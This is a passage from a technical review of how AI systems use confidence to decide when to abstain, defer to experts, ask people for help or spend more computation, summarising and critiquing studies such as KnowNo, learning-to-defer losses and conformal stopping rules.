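A good joint score also limits how much expected reward a system's decisions can lose. Let d be the average amount by which the system's joint log score, where lower is better, exceeds the ideal Bayesian forecast's score from the same data. Wen and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on the system's forecast loses at most √(2d) in expected reward compared with acting on the ideal one. For d = 0.005, the limit is 0.1. This holds for any decision whose reward depends only on the outcomes the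 forecast covers. A good score on single cases does not guarantee this limit for decisions that involve several cases.

They also study a form of Thompson sampling that needs only simulated outcomes from a system's joint predictions, and prove that it achieves near-optimal regret when those predictions are accurate. The method doesn't require a particular representation of uncertainty, so a non-Bayesian network could use it if it predicted sets of outcomes well enough. Calibration tests on single cases do not establish that ability. Osband and colleagues compared learning methods on simulated data and found that some did much better than others when ten predictions were scored together.

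## Controlled tests of systems that abstain or ask for help

In the driving simulations, engineers wrote the rule that turned uncertainty into braking. A language model that may decline to answer usually has no such rule, so its confidence could be informative without affecting its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does.

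### Whether language models act on their confidence

The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of that answer, corrected by temperature scaling, and in a separate request asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In phase 2, they added abstaining as a fifth option. In phase 3, they altered the internal activity of one model, and in phase 4, they told the models how confident they had to be to answer. They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that already abstain fairly often when given the option.

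GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2, when it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant text. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This figure depends on the instructions, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

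GPT-4o also shifted only gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. According to the fitted curve, it abstained 73% of the time at 57% confidence and still abstained 27% of the time at 97%. A model with calibrated confidence that answered only above 77% would be right on more than 77% of its answers. GPT-4o was right on 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it answered everything. It could have chosen which questions to answer much better by using its confidence. On separate questions its AUROC was 0.90, and if the confidence of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

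To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity. They averaged this activity over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, did the same for 25 where its preference was weak, and took the difference. Then they added or subtracted multiples of this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions. With its activity unchanged, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Pushing the activity towards low confidence raised abstention to as much as 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered abstention to 7.0%.

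The experiment shows that researchers can adjust something inside the model that controls abstention, but it is less certain that this is the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers selected the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to pick the fifth option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which nearly determines whether the model abstains.

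The models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with their token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities, so the models' decisions reflected more than the probability of the chosen token.

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer if their confidence exceeded a threshold and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. Higher thresholds produced more requests, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 70%, it should have answered, but its chance of asking was about 68% according to the fitted model. Given the same instructions, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings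 and used the one that worked best. Developers can't assume that a model will apply a stated threshold correctly. They can avoid the problem by measuring confidence from outside the model and applying the threshold in ordinary code.

### Accuracy and coverage

Abstaining changes both a system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Steering Gemma from low to high confidence raised its coverage from 33.5% to 93% and lowered its selective accuracy from 59.2% to 53.7%. An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accuracy varies with coverage as the threshold for answering changes. Gemma's curve is almost flat, so the questions it skipped were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered.

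A useful curve is steeper. Suppose a classifier reads ten scans, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The last two columns of the table show the whole system's accuracy when a doctor reads the remaining scans and gets 80% or 50% right.

| Scans answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | With an 80% doctor | With a 50% doctor |
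|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Top seven | 70% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| Top four | 40% | 100% | 88% | 70% |
| None | 0% | – | 80% | 50% |

The curve measures discrimination, so it is a good way to compare two confidence measures for the same classifier. The best threshold also depends on the doctor's accuracy, so the curve alone doesn't identify it. With the same classifier and the same curve, the classifier should answer four scans if it is paired with the more accurate doctor and seven if it is paired with the other.

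### Learning when to defer

To defer only when the helper is more likely to be right, a system must predict both its own accuracy and the helper's on each case. Systems that learn to defer therefore need training data that includes the helper's answers as well as the true labels.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows why training a classifier on its own, then comparing its confidence with a second model's estimate that the expert is right, can waste the classifier's limited capacity. Suppose a doctor is always right about common tumours, which make up 60% of cases, and a small classifier can't learn both common and rare tumours well. Trained alone, the classifier might be right on 80% of each type. If the doctor takes the common tumours, the system is right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% of cases. A classifier that concentrated on the rare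 tumours might reach 95% on them and raise the total to 98%, even though it would be less accurate across all cases on its own.

Their method trains both parts together. The network gets one output for each label and one more for deferring, and the softmax function makes all of them sum to 1. The loss is

−ln p(true label) − [expert is right] · ln p(defer)

The bracket is 1 when the expert is right on that training case and 0 otherwise. With the best possible outputs, p(defer) = e⁺/(1 + e⁺), where e⁺ is the expert's chance of being right, and the output for each label is its probability divided by 1 + e⁺. If the most likely label has a 60% probability and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 33% for that label and 44% for deferring, so the system defers.

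Mozannar and Sontag can also make the classifier specialize by giving less weight to labels that the expert gets right. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups, where a simple expert handled one group, ignoring those labels entirely beat separately trained models by 6.4 percentage points on average. The advantage disappeared when the weight was one half or more. Joint training also needed less data. With 2,000 training photographs and an expert that recognized five of ten categories, the jointly trained system was right on 70.1% of test images, compared with 62.3% for separately trained models.

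Another test used real people's labels for photographs. The researchers simulated an average annotator by drawing from about fifty labels for each image, and this simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | Whole system right | Coverage | Classifier right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate confidence models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

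Separate models did no better than the annotator working alone. Joint training did better, but it sent 48% of the images to the annotator instead of 21%. The extra 28 questions per 100 images prevented about 1.2 errors, so they are worthwhile only if asking one is less than about 4% as bad as making an error. The loss above has no penalty for asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, published four years later in 2024, allows a fixed penalty for consulting the expert in addition to the penalty for the expert's mistakes.

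Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag classified tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and compared false alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with the same accuracy for both groups. When the system deferred by comparing separate confidence scores for the classifier and the expert, the gap rose to 0.449. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. Testing the classifier and expert separately isn't enough, because the combined system's errors depend on which cases each handles.

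In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) discovered another fault in the jointly trained network. Its outputs imply that the expert is right with probability p(defer)/[1 − p(defer)]. For the 44% above, this gives the correct 80%. But p(defer) can exceed one half, and an output of 60% implies that the expert is right 150% of the time. In a test with ten categories of photographs, the implied probability exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the images.

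After the researchers capped these values at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.6%. Their alternative uses a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for whether the expert is right. This reduced the error to 3.0% with comparable accuracy, but the label probabilities no longer sum to 1. The original fault matters little if the system only compares its outputs and asking has no drawbacks. It matters when asking does have drawbacks, because the rule for when to ask a fallible helper depends on how much better the helper is than the system.

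### Robots that ask which action to take

A household robot often needs help because its instructions are ambiguous. If a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can't learn from training data, however much it has, which one that person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner for such cases that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

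A language model receives a description of the scene and proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the letters, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Reducing each action to one letter prevents long descriptions from getting low probabilities merely because they contain more words.

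Before using the robot, the researchers collect 400 scenarios in which they know the right option and record the model's confidence in it. For a target of 85%, they rank these confidences from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the threshold. Suppose it is 25%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and every other option less than 25%, the set contains both bowls and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 80%, the set contains only that bowl and the robot acts. Ren and colleagues use a slightly lower threshold, chosen so that there is a 99% probability that calibrating on their 400 scenarios achieves the target rate.

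The usual conformal guarantee then applies, so the set contains the right option in at least 85% of similar new scenarios. If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot chooses the right action at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to a right action in the sequence.

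The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a threshold. They tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. A robot arm sorted toy food over several steps with a target of 75%, and a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%.

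| Task and method | Plan right | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both the sorting and kitchen tests and asked for help less often than Simple Set. It completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover errors in perceiving objects or carrying out actions. The sorting arm needed help in 92% of trials, and the kitchen robot asked about 67 questions per 100 tasks to correct roughly 25 plans.

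Better probabilities reduce the number of questions. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the plan was still right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. Conformal calibration thus maintains the success rate when the model is badly calibrated, but the person has to answer more questions. According to Ren and colleagues, the prediction sets are as small as possible on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones, which is a practical reason to train with a proper scoring rule.

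KnowNo also treats all mistakes alike. Leaving an option with a 20% probability out of the prediction set is acceptable if the resulting mistake is picking up the wrong cup, but not if it is putting metal in a microwave. A planner with a known loss for each mistake could apply the expected-loss rule to each option instead, but it would need accurate probabilities and would lose KnowNo's guarantee.

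Later work keeps the rule and tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce small conformal sets, and reports smaller sets and lower help rates than the methods it was compared with. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes successors that distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks or combine the uncertainty of single steps with that of a whole task. It also cautions that conformal prediction assumes new cases resemble the calibration cases, which is less plausible when a system takes a sequence of actions. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when no independent check exists, since a robot can't verify what a person meant.

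### Missing evidence and unclear rules

A content moderation system may need help because evidence is missing, such as a video's transcript, or because the platform's policy doesn't cover the case. A reviewer can help with the first problem, but someone has to change the policy to fix the second. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Zefr, the Technion and Reichman University, let language models report which problem they had. The model answers 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an inconclusive definition. The plan is to send cases marked 2 to senior reviewers and to use those marked 3 to update the policy or retrain the model.

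The paper calls missing evidence aleatoric and unclear rules epistemic. These labels fit poorly, because finding the transcript would remove the doubt about the video. Distinguishing the two is still useful because it shows who could resolve the case.

A small statistical model then combines these flags with token probabilities and stated confidence to predict whether the language model is right. On 1,680 English texts, this raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC to 0.93, from 0.84 with the best single measure. Results were mixed on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Removing the two flags increased costs, especially for two of the Gemini models. Asking the models to reason before answering inflated their confidence and worsened calibration, so the researchers dropped that step.

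The reported costs are too low because the researchers' formula counts each caught error twice. It leaves out the charge for a missed error and then also subtracts that charge from the total. The researchers set the cost of a human review at 64% of the cost of an error. On the English texts, never asking for a review cost $127. For GPT-4o-mini, they report $38 for their method, with 148 reviews, and $132 for the best single measure, with 331. Charging once for every missed error and once for every review gives about $123 for their method and $219 for the single measure. Predicting errors more accurately therefore still saved about $96 compared with the single measure, but only about $4 compared with never asking. A threshold fitted to the corrected costs would request fewer reviews and might save more.

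The experiment also included no reviewers. The researchers assumed that a review always corrects the error, and they did not test whether sending unclear rules to policy staff improves the policy.

### Agents that ask clarifying questions

When people give software agents longer tasks, such as repairing code or setting file permissions, they often leave out something the agent needs. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version was complete, and each of the others had an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. They tested five recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

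The gaps had different effects. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some stopped to ask. When the context was unclear, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run on average. When the constraints were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points.

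The agents received no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. For example, if an agent asks a question in 40% of runs, succeeds in 10% of those runs without a reply, and succeeds in 60% of runs on the complete version, the estimated gain is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the reply supplies everything that was missing.

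On this estimate, answers would let agents finish much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most constraint violations. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal, because it has nothing to produce, but it may not notice that it lacks a rule against opening a certain folder. Its confidence in completing the task can then be high and correct. The decision to ask should therefore depend on the probability that the next action is forbidden, rather than the probability that the task will succeed. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so measuring a model's confidence alone would not predict how often the finished product asks.

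*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied coding agents that could question a simulated user before starting work. Excess questions required effort from the user without improving the result, and irrelevant material offset any useful information they brought in. The study also examined which questions users can answer, since a question about a detail the user has never considered has no value, however uncertain the agent is.

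### The ideal helper

The helpers in these tests are easier to rely on than a person would be. None was busy or became less accurate after many questions. Kumaran and colleagues described the adviser to their models as perfect, and never supplied the advice the models requested. The experts in the deferral studies were formulas or random draws from stored labels, and Ren and colleagues assumed that people faithfully provide help.

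These guarantees depend on the person answering correctly. In the kitchen, KnowNo's plan was right 87% of the time and the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. If the person had chosen the wrong option one time in ten, the share of correct plans could have fallen to about 80%, below the 85% target, even with the same conformal sets. Developers could allow for a fixed error rate by choosing a stricter target, but this would produce larger sets and more questions. At the 67% rate, a person supervising ten such robots, each starting a task every five minutes, would already receive a question about every 45 seconds.

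## Controlled tests of systems that decide how long to think

An uncertain system can often spend more computation on a question before it asks a person. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 2016, when Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time. This method lets a recurrent network (one that processes its input in repeated steps) learn how many steps to spend on each input. Early-exit networks, from the same year, return an answer from an intermediate layer when the input is easy. Today's reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can also stop partway through it.

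### Stopping when confidence is high

In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the system pauses the model after each paragraph of reasoning and adds text that ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer. The model's confidence in this trial answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 90% and 80% has a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 85%. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the trial answer. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. Other signals include the entropy of the first answer token and the output of a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right.

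If confidence were calibrated when the system stopped, a 90% threshold would keep errors to 10% or less of the returned answers. Wang, Suresh and colleagues found that the threshold needed for a given error rate differed greatly between signals.

Repeated checking adds another difficulty. Suppose a model's trial answers are right throughout the chain on half the questions and wrong throughout on the other half. At any one check, the signal is high for 45% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so 90% of the answers with a high signal are right. If the system checks up to ten times, stops at the first high signal, and the readings are independent, it stops on nearly all the right answers but also on 40% of the wrong ones. Only 71% of the answers it returns are then right. Developers therefore have to test the whole stopping rule, because good calibration at each check isn't enough.

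### Two thresholds and a chosen error rate

A rule that stops only when confidence reaches a threshold spends the most computation on questions the model can't solve, because confidence never gets that high. *Conformal Thinking* adds a lower threshold, below which the system gives up. Wald's sequential test also has two thresholds, but reaching either one selects an answer.

A fixed lower threshold would catch only chains whose confidence falls. The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* can therefore rise as the model uses up its budget:

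lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and B is the budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it rises, and s is the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between them. With l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5, c = 0.001 and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the threshold is 4% after 2,000 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 86% after 8,000. A chain stuck at 40% confidence would end after about 4,800 tokens.

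To set the thresholds, developers run the model at full length on held-out questions with known answers, then replay the chains with many candidate thresholds. A wrong answer returned at the upper threshold counts as one error. Giving up counts as an error to the extent that continuing would have worked. If the answer would have been right at four of the ten remaining steps, the error is 0.4. Developers keep a candidate if

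average error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of held-out questions, ε is the chosen error rate and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds ε. Among the remaining candidates, they choose the one that wastes the fewest steps. They set the upper threshold first, then the lower one, each for its own error rate.

With 50 held-out questions and δ = 10%, the safety margin is 15 percentage points. A target of 20% therefore allows at most two wrong answers among the 50. No threshold can qualify for a target of 10%, because that would require at least 116 questions even with no errors.

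The error rate at the upper threshold is also calculated over all questions, including those on which the system never stops early. If only 40% of questions stop at that threshold, a 20% target would allow half of those answers to be wrong. *ThinkJev* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers a model gives without thinking. It covers decisions with fixed options, such as which queue should receive a support ticket. The model thinks first whenever its immediate confidence is below a threshold. The error rate stayed within every usable target on the Qwen3.5 models but slightly exceeded the loosest one on Qwen3.8-27B.

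Wang, Suresh and colleagues tested their method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ran the test 40 times, each time holding out 50 problems chosen at random. The error rate on the other problems stayed below the target when the method included the safety margin, but exceeded it in many runs without the margin.

The savings depended on how many questions the model could solve. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the saving. When half or more were unsolvable, many chains used the whole budget until the researchers added the lower threshold, which reduced token use at similar accuracy. The researchers plotted the savings as curves and gave no overall percentage. As a rough illustration, suppose a quarter of questions are solvable and their chains stop at 3,000 tokens, while the rest would use the full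 budget of 10,000. Stopping the rest at 4,800 tokens would lower the average from 8,250 to 4,350.

The lower threshold worked less well when the held-out chains were much shorter than the test chains, because its schedule depends on chain length. This mismatch affected the upper threshold less.

### One chain or several

A system can also use computation to run several independent chains and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. A longer chain can correct an earlier step but may also build on a mistake in it. Separate chains don't share such a mistake unless the model tends to make it every time. If each chain has a 60% chance of being right and all the wrong ones give the same answer, a vote of five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time, and adding more chains lowers its accuracy further.

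Xiong and colleagues generate one complete reasoning chain and then decide whether to generate more. After each sentence in the chain, they measure the model's probability for each answer option. A small network uses these probabilities and other measurements, such as the number of hedging words, to estimate the chance that the final answer is right. The system accepts the answer if this estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, it generates more chains, up to ten in all, and stops when the vote among their answers is settled.

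The researchers trained this network only on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each of four data sets, they used 500 questions to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the best. The thresholds were 0.65 for MedQA, 0.60 for MedMCQA, 0.80 for MMLU and 0.20 for the mathematics set MathQA. A low threshold can mean that the estimates are too low or that extra chains seldom help.

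Across five models and four data sets, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens than full self-consistency, and accuracy changed by −0.41 percentage points (±0.58). Compared with voting that stops once the chains agree, it used 36.6% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by −0.31 points (±0.58). All the baselines draw several chains, so these comparisons don't show how much accuracy the extra chains added. The method also has to finish its first chain, so it can't save tokens on that chain.

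### Estimating the gain from more computation

Extra computation often brings little improvement. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), an extended thinking mode took about 6.8 times as long as a light one and raised accuracy by 3.98 percentage points. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that returns diminish as reasoning gets longer, and that longer reasoning can change right answers to wrong ones. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that when a system has already generated several solutions, choosing the shortest can match or beat self-consistency.

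Low confidence is therefore not enough reason to continue. Suppose 15 extra responses are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. They would raise it from 95% to 96% on one question, from 55% to 85% on another, and leave it at 5% on a third. Only the second question meets the threshold, but a rule based on confidence alone would use the most responses on the third.

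Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026) make this argument against confidence rules in *AERA*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each question up to 128 times, and recorded the combined answer after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, they compared the answers at successive checkpoints up to 64 responses. The answer stayed wrong 486 times, stayed right 250 times, changed from wrong to right 42 times and changed from right to wrong 14 times. In six of those last 14 cases, the share of responses supporting the leading answer rose.

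These counterexamples are few, and that share fell in only four of the 42 recoveries, so agreement usually moved in the right direction. The 486 cases in which the answer stayed wrong support the argument better, because a rule that waits for agreement may use its whole budget on such questions without correcting them.

AERA's controller is a small network that reads 55 measurements at each checkpoint, including how strongly the responses agree and how long the leading answer has led. It scores the chance that the current answer is wrong but will be right at a later checkpoint. If the score reaches a threshold, the system draws enough responses to reach the next checkpoint and decides again. In training, the value of continuing from checkpoint c to checkpoint t is

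zₜ − z_c − λ(Kₜ − K_c) / K_max

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, K is the computation used so far, K_max is the computation used by all 128 responses, and λ is its price. With λ at 0.1, correcting an answer is always worth the computation, so cost affects the decision only through the choice of threshold.

This training target overstates the value of computation because it uses hindsight. Suppose the combined answer to a question has an independent 50% chance of being right at each checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, there is a 48% chance that the answer is wrong and will be right at one or more of the next five. But the system can't tell when the answer is right, so continuing has no expected gain.

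The table compares AERA with two rules based on agreement. Early stopping ends sampling when five responses in a row agree. Adaptive-Consistency ends it when the probability that the leading answer is really more common than the runner-up is at least 95%, which takes four responses if they all agree. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Rule | GSM8K responses | GSM8K accuracy | GPQA responses | GPQA accuracy |
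|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 32.0 | 93.99% | 32.0 | 37.75% |
| Always 128 | 128.0 | 94.12% | 128.0 | 38.65% |
| Early stopping | 20.3 | 94.31% | 115.8 | 38.85% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 9.4 | 94.43% | 81.8 | 38.99% |
| AERA | 8.7 | 94.35% | 34.0 | 38.44% |

AERA's method of predicting the gain had no demonstrated advantage over Adaptive-Consistency when the researchers limited Adaptive-Consistency to no more computation than AERA used. AERA was 0.09 percentage points less accurate on GSM8K and 0.93 points less accurate on GPQA, both within the margin of error. AERA does seem to save more than half the responses on GPQA, but the researchers chose its threshold after seeing the results, and Adaptive-Consistency can also run with a less demanding threshold.

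The controller did learn something about individual questions. Shuffling its stopping points among the GPQA questions lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 33.9%. On 16 GPQA questions where a right answer later turned wrong, AERA was right 69% of the time and Adaptive-Consistency 37%. But the researchers selected these questions in hindsight, which favours any rule that tends to stop early.

In a test on 300 new GSM8K questions, AERA used 96% fewer tokens than generating 128 responses per question, and its accuracy was 92.61%, compared with 93.01% for the 128 responses. But AERA stopped after four responses on 283 of the questions, and always stopping after four gave 92.47% accuracy, so nearly all of the saving was possible without a controller.

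*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the gain from extra compute before the system starts its full answer. For each training question, the researchers measure accuracy with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses and find the number that maximizes accuracy minus a penalty per response. They adjust the penalty until average compute fits the budget, then train a classifier to predict the best number from features of the question and one quick call to the model.

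The reported relative improvement in accuracy on the MATH data set is up to 12.8%. That figure matches a comparison between 55.4% accuracy with an average of 2.58 responses per question and 49.1% with a fixed two. Assigning budgets at random reached 51.5% with an average of 2.98 responses, so the gain from deciding well which questions got more responses was closer to four percentage points. Only 40 of the 200 questions were held out from the classifier's training.

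### Trusting, falling back or expanding

*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) presents a controller that can stop and return the current answer, stop and return a more conservative one, or spend more computation. In one experiment, the extra computation draws more solutions. The current answer is the one a separate model scores highest, and the fallback is the majority answer. In the other experiment, the extra computation is another round of criticism and revision, and the fallback is an answer from before the latest changes.

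For each action, the controller estimates the probability of success, corrects that estimate using held-out cases, and subtracts penalties for the computation required and for uncertainty in the estimate. The estimate for expanding accounts for eventual success but not for the computation used in later rounds.

Another revision can also spoil a good draft. If the draft is right with probability A, and a revision fixes a wrong draft with probability f and spoils a right one with probability g, revising is worthwhile when

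(1 − A)f − Ag > price of the revision

If revision fixes a wrong draft with probability f = 0.3 and breaks a right one with probability g = 0.1, revising a draft that has a 60% chance of being right raises expected accuracy by six percentage points. Revising a draft with a 90% chance lowers it by six points, so it would be a mistake even if revision took no computation.

In the experiment with more solutions, the controller used 30% less computation than the best fixed policy chosen in advance, and its average accuracy was 72.6% compared with 72.3%. With revisions, it used 16% less, and its accuracy was 68.4% compared with 68.1%. A fitted-Q controller, which uses reinforcement learning to estimate the total future value of each action, did about as well. Liang and Kawaguchi's controller used slightly less computation in all four repeated runs, but the differences in accuracy after subtracting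 a penalty for computation were too small to distinguish from chance. Generating its training data also takes computation, and the savings would make up for this only after roughly 3,000 to 20,000 questions.

Calibration helped, because it reduced the ECE for all three estimates and improved the controller's decisions. The estimate for expanding remained the least accurate.

### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

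If confidence rises with length whether or not the answer is right, a threshold rule will eventually stop on a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence against a general rise of this kind. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six data sets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one factual data set, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence was better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64).

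The reasoning models' calibration also improved as their chains of thought progressed, and worsened when the researchers removed passages that explored alternatives or revised earlier steps. Comparing Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off would be especially useful because both modes use the same weights, but the paper prints identical results for the thinking mode and for a different model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

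*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for other models. Overconfidence still increased with difficulty.

These results mostly compare different models, and giving one model a larger budget may have a different effect. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, while a system that could search for evidence was right 89.3%. Missing information probably limited the models more than too little thinking did.

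*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. Moving from low to high reasoning raised o3-mini's ECE by seven percentage points and Claude's by two. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals average confidence. The increase suggests that more reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, but it doesn't measure calibration across all questions.

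*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on questions from a prediction market. The paper suggests that long chains of reasoning may reinforce an initial guess, but comparing different models can't establish that cause.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) claims that calibration error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, but its measurements don't support this. On 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. That is impossible with these ECE values, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between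 average confidence and average accuracy.

The more reliable findings are compatible if reasoning improves calibration when the model can use it to check an answer, as in a calculation, and worsens calibration when the model lacks the facts and can only add arguments. No single experiment here varies both reasoning length and available information enough to confirm this. Training also affects calibration. RLCR improved it by basing rewards on the confidence a model states after reasoning. Developers should therefore refit the stopping threshold when they change the reasoning budget.

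### Deadlines and the choice to ask a person

Most of these tests penalize token use but ignore time. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 artificial problems about when to stop. Without deadlines, thinking reduced the average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057. With a deadline, an answer must arrive on time to provide that gain.

*System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that chose commands in a game and handed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. Handing over 30% of one model's decisions raised accuracy from 56% to 75% when the reasoner had unlimited time. But the game needed a decision every half second, and the reasoner typically wrote 1,300 tokens for each, which was too slow for real-time play. Handing over the least confident decisions beat handing over random ones only for models whose confidence separated right decisions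 from wrong ones, which was not true of two of the most accurate untrained models.

The tests also rely mainly on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and other tasks with checkable answers. A system can interrupt a calculation to produce a short trial answer and measure its probability, but an unfinished report or plan has no such answer. Wang, Suresh and colleagues limited their tests to mathematics and science partly because existing confidence signals don't work well on less structured tasks.

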